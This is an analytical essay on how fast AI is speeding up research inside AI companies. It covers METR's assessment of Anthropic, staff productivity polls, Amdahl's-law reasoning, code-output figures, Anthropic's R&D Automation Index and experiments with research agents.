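| Research labour | Effort if σ = 0.5 | Effort if σ = 0.83 | Effort if σ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.8 | 2.8 | 3.9 |
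| 100 times | 1.98 | 6.0 | 22 |
| 1,000 times | 2.00 | 10 | 166 |
| Unlimited | 2 | 32 | No limit |

Duplicated work could make progress speed up by less than these figures. If λ is 0.5, the pace of progress rises with the square root of effort, so the thousandfold increase in labour makes progress 1.4 times as fast with an elasticity of 0.5 and 13 times as fast with an elasticity of 1.5. Coordination matters much more at the higher elasticity. If the laboratory can use only a tenth of its new researchers productively, effort rises to 22 times its original level instead of 166 times with an elasticity of 1.5, but to 1.98 times instead of 2.00 times with an elasticity of 0.5.

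The laboratory could also move chips between tasks. Suppose half of its chips run AI researchers and half run experiments. Moving 90% of the researchers' chips to experiments would cut labour from 1,000 to 100 times its original level and raise experimental compute to 1.9 times its original level. Research effort would rise from 2.0 to 3.7 if the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute were 0.5, but fall from 166 to 25 if it were 1.5.

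Once labour has grown a thousandfold, doubling experimental compute would double research effort if the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute is 0.5, but add only about 7% if it is 1.5. Managers could therefore learn which case they were in by giving some teams more chips and comparing their output with that of other teams.

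## What research inside AI companies shows so far

AI companies still employ human researchers, so most of the evidence from inside them is about AI that helps those researchers. The most detailed account is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026 after an 11-week study of the company. METR's staff interviewed about 15 employees and saw test scores for unreleased models, internal surveys, and records of staffing and training compute. They did not ask to use the unreleased models.

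Most of the team concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A task is well specified if someone can state the goal clearly and grade the result. The team would not have been surprised if the true speedup was closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have gained points on it 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

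That interval understates the uncertainty. It covers errors in each model's score but not the choice of models, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). The result also depends on an assumption about how hard the test problems are. Suppose a model's score on a test rises from 50% to 60% in six months, and its successor's rises from 85% to 95% in the next six. Whether progress sped up depends on how much harder the last problems are than the middle ones. Different assumptions gave METR estimates from 1.1, which would be hard to tell from no change, to 2.9, which would be a dramatic acceleration. Most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that the estimate falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other developers' models.

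People who see only released models have less reason to believe in a lasting acceleration. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the public data also fit a single jump when Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos, with progress otherwise continuing at its old pace. METR could also include three unreleased models that Anthropic finished training between July and October. Anthropic's documentation for Haiku 5.5 had reported an acceleration of 1.7 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's figure is higher, which METR attributes to including newer models.

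METR also gives reasons it could be wrong in either direction. Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look better than it is. The index also favours tasks with checkable answers, and AI may have improved less at other work. On the other hand, some growth rates had risen further in the most recent data, and gains on the index have sometimes understated gains in real use.

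### The evidence Anthropic withheld

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR kept control of its conclusions and could tell readers when one depended on something they couldn't see, but it acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. This is plausible, since rivals could use a list of what had sped up Anthropic's research. But the redactions also prevent outsiders from checking whether METR weighed the evidence well.

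In August, Anthropic publicly described the speed-up from AI as large but less than twofold. Brinsa reports that the private version of the same document put the central estimate just below twofold and called a higher figure, above twofold, plausible. METR calculated a 1.97-fold speed-up from one of the indicators in the private version. It concluded that the public version "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

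In his 5 November post, McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its pace in the coming weeks. That analysis could fill some of the gaps if it includes the data on staff and experiments that METR had to leave out, but an overall figure alone would add little.

### Causes of the acceleration

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, which makes a doubling of the pace of progress more surprising. If half of Anthropic's earlier progress came from growing compute, and that half continued at its old pace, everything else would have had to speed up threefold to double the total (0.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 2). METR had thought a marked acceleration unlikely, partly because progress depends heavily on compute and partly because research has diminishing returns.

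METR tentatively estimates that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. At that share, if the overall pace doubled, AI alone would have made progress about 1.8 times as fast. Other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor, and Anthropic's staff disagreed with one another about how much of the speed-up came from AI.

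The 80% figure is less certain than the doubling. METR could compare Anthropic's test scores before and after October 2025, but it had no similar company with the same hires that did not use AI, so it had to rely on interviews, surveys and evidence it could not publish.

Employees told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting them, although there were signs that fully autonomous work would soon contribute more. In McCandlish's summary, METR's view is that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. The acceleration is therefore evidence that researchers have better tools, and only indirect evidence about whether AI can replace them.

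METR also looked for anything likely to stop progress in the next 12 months. It saw no sign of a major bottleneck in algorithms, training compute, experimental compute or data. But it said it was not confident in this conclusion, and its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information. Anthropic redacted the supporting analysis, so outsiders can't tell how close any of the limits might be.

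One doubling of pace is a weak basis for what Mowshowitz calls a naive extrapolation, that AI is less than a year from being able to design its own successors. The doubling doesn't show self-sustaining acceleration either, because Anthropic was still hiring people and adding compute. The calibration by Cunningham and colleagues depends on how much each improvement in AI adds to research effort, which METR's overall figure does not measure. Still, forecasters had underestimated recent progress. Mowshowitz notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

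### Why people report 12 times and the company gets two

Anthropic's staff reported much larger gains in their own work. In informal Slack polls in October, employees with access to the most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, this was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5.

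Amdahl's law offers a tempting explanation for the gap between 12 and two. If AI makes a share f of the work 12 times as fast and leaves the rest alone, an overall speed-up of two requires

(1 − f) + f/12 = 1/2

This gives an f of about 0.55, so AI would have left about 45% of the work untouched. The untouched share would be 75% if the company's true speed-up was 1.3 times, and 27% if it was 3 times.

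On this reading, AI leaves 45% of the work untouched, so even infinitely fast AI could make the company only 2.2 times as fast as before. The earlier rise in the staff's own figure from six to 12 would have raised the company's speed only from 1.8 to two times its old pace. Anthropic would already have most of the speed that this kind of help can provide.

But METR considered the polls very weak evidence. People voted with emoji reactions and put little effort into their answers. The question is also hard to answer well. When Anthropic reported a fourfold gain from an earlier model, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* said the number could mean that the company would be equally happy with its present AI, or with no AI and technical staff who could each do four hours of work in every hour. By that standard, a figure of 12 would mean that each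 employee was worth 12 of the same person without AI, which few people could judge about themselves.

Staff may also have reported how much AI sped up their work, when the company needed to know how much it increased the value of that work. METR (2026) surveyed technical workers and asked about speed and value separately. It warned that reported speed can rise because people take on extra tasks that AI makes quick, but which they would otherwise have considered low priority.

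Suppose a researcher using AI finishes in one week what would have taken her 12 weeks by hand. One of those 12 weeks of work is her usual work, and the other 11 are extra tests and charts she would not have made without AI. If a week's worth of extras is a tenth as valuable as a week of her usual work, the total is worth 1 + 1.1 = 2.1 usual weeks. She could truthfully report working 12 times as fast, but the value of her work would only have about doubled, even if nothing in the company is a bottleneck.

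In August 2025, Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers. HotNews.ro's *O companie evaluată la 350 de miliarde de dolari* reports that 27% of their work with Claude consisted of tasks that nobody would otherwise have done. Some of these tasks may have been very useful. Brinsa describes a researcher who told METR that AI had led colleagues to try far more ideas, including experiments they once skipped because they would have taken too long to implement.

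Research also isn't a single job with a fixed list of steps, so Amdahl's formula fits it poorly. While a model trains, a researcher can start another experiment, read a colleague's results or drop a project that no longer looks promising. Researchers may also take on larger problems, as Gustafson's computer users did.

However, Brinsa points out that an experiment set up in an afternoon can still be delayed by a training run, and that ten quick experiments may produce nothing worth keeping. If everyone sets up experiments faster, they may also compete for the same chips.

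The formula for research labour and experimental compute shows that we can infer little about such limits from the figure of two. The table compares two possible companies with the same chips. In the first, the polls are right, but researchers depend heavily on experiments. In the second, people exaggerate their gains fourfold, but good researchers can do more with the same experiments.

| | If the polls are right | If the polls exaggerate |
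|---|---|---|
| Research labour compared with no AI | 12 times | 3 times |
| Elasticity of substitution between labour and compute | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Research effort now | 1.8 times | 1.8 times |
| Research effort if labour doubles again | 1.9 times | 2.8 times |

If progress rises in proportion to effort, both companies would match METR's estimate that AI alone has made Anthropic's progress about 1.8 times as fast. But the first has almost reached its limit, while the second would speed up a great deal with the next improvement in AI. Another year of data could help distinguish the two cases if METR can repeat its assessment and staff answer a more careful survey.

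### More code than finished work

Code output is easier to measure than research output. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that its engineers shipped eight times as much code per quarter as they had in earlier years. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own opinion, assumed that each line was as good and as concise as before. He then estimated, under all his models, that coding agents alone had more than doubled what a researcher could achieve.

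The increase in code is hard to reconcile with a strict bottleneck. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time coding and half on other work, and every project needs both in fixed proportions. If coding becomes instant, they can spend all their time on the other work and finish twice as many projects, which need twice as much code. By the same reasoning, they could write eight times as much code only if coding had taken up at least seven-eighths of their time. As a commenter on Kwa's post noted, the argument also assumes that people write only code they need.

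That last assumption is doubtful. When code takes almost no effort to write, people write programs they once wouldn't have bothered with, and AI may use more lines to do the same job. Kwa says that others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion. His estimate happens to be close to METR's overall figure, but he estimated how much more each researcher gets done, while METR estimated how fast the company's models improve.

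Experiments could avoid many of these problems by randomly deciding when programmers may use AI. In one such experiment, METR found that AI tools from early 2025 made experienced open-source developers about 20% slower. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* why a second attempt gave unreliable results. More developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and they probably included the people who benefited most from it. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Developers who ran several AI agents at once could not reliably report how long each task took.

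The usual way of measuring a tool's effect gets harder as people come to depend on the tool. Researchers would now have to pay people enough to give up AI for a while, or compare teams with different amounts of access to it. The earlier slowdown is a poor guide to the effect of AI in late 2026, but it does give reason to distrust people's impressions of how much faster AI makes them.

Other companies have seen clear gains on individual tasks. The Decoder's *Frontier Radar #2* describes three field experiments, at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company, in which people completed about 26% more programming tasks on average with AI. It also reports that company-wide gains are smaller and harder to measure, partly because people have to check AI's output and organisations change slowly.

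The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match, according to MIT Sloan's September 2026 account of their work. If coding became 2.8 times as fast and everything else took as long as before, the 30% rise in releases would imply, by Amdahl's law, that AI did not speed up about 64% of the work.

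The objections to the same calculation for Anthropic apply here too. Some of the extra code may have been of little use, or each release may have contained more code. Downloads are a useful further check because they depend on whether anyone wants the software. If people are already choosing between thousands of similar programs, better coding tools may increase the number of programs available much more than the number people use. Demand is less of a problem for an AI company's research, since the company can use a better algorithm immediately in its own next model.

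Anthropic has estimated the effect of such bottlenecks on the wider economy. It first calculated that widespread use of AI could add 1.8 percentage points a year to the growth of American labour productivity. The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half* reports that the company lowered this to between 1.0 and 1.2 points after allowing for tasks that Claude failed, and to between 0.6 and 0.8 points after also allowing for essential tasks that AI could not speed up. The analysis used conversations from November 2025, so newer models would probably fail less often. The second reduction would remain, however, unless AI also learned to do the tasks that hold up the rest.

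### How much of the research AI leads

Anthropic also measures how much of its own AI research Claude can do with limited supervision. Its R&D Automation Index rates work on Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0, where people do everything, to AL5, where AI works without them. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that the share of work at this level rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. In more than 90% of the work, AI did at least large parts of the task under close direction. Anthropic found no area in which Claude worked fully autonomously.

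If Claude had taken over the whole 26%, including its supervision, and nothing else had changed, research would have become only 1.35 times as fast, by Amdahl's law. For research to double in speed, people would also have had to do the other 74% about 1.5 times as fast. These figures are consistent with METR's finding that most of the gain comes from assistance.

The index has obvious weaknesses. Anthropic compiled it from Slack messages and other work records, and used AI to help rate them. The company acknowledges the risk of having AI judge work done by AI, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. The records may also leave out the unspecified work that Narayanan thinks will stay with people. An independent group could check the index by rating a sample of the same projects and interviewing the people who supervised them.

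Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by the writer Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and AI comes close to automating it fully by the end of that year. The rise from 1% to 26% was fast, but Claude probably first took over the tasks that were easiest to specify and check, so the rest may take longer. Progress also may not rise in proportion to the share of work that AI leads. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, and much of their work could have been low-priority.

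In September 2026, OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can, with people directing it, do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed someone to intervene. The system may save a researcher days of work, but the researcher has to be available when it gets stuck. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

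### Agents that run their own experiments

Automated research works best when a computer can score the result. In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and co-founder of OpenAI, let an agent improve the training of a small language model. The agent changed the code, trained the model briefly, kept the change if the model improved, then tried another. Karpathy reported that over about two days it made some 700 attempts and found about 20 improvements. Together they cut the time needed to train a model as good as OpenAI's GPT-2 by 11%, from 2.02 hours to 1.80.

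Karpathy had already tuned this code himself, so the agent found things that an expert had missed. It could also keep going through hundreds of failures that would have bored most people. But Karpathy had chosen the goal, written the starting code and supplied a score for judging each change. The experiments also finished quickly because the model was small. If each attempt had taken a month, 700 attempts in sequence would have taken more than 58 years, even if the agent had thought a hundred times as fast.

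Agents get no such score in open-ended research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 research questions from unpublished work for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering in the two cases studied, but the original authors rejected both results. Kirgis and colleagues got a similar outcome when they repeated one case with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

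The two cases suggest that the agents' ability to write the code and run the experiments was not enough to produce research that specialists would accept. The sample is tiny, though, and the original authors may have preferred their own approach to the question. A fairer test would use reviewers who did not know which papers came from people. People had also chosen the agents' questions, so even an accepted paper would not have shown whether AI could find a question worth asking.
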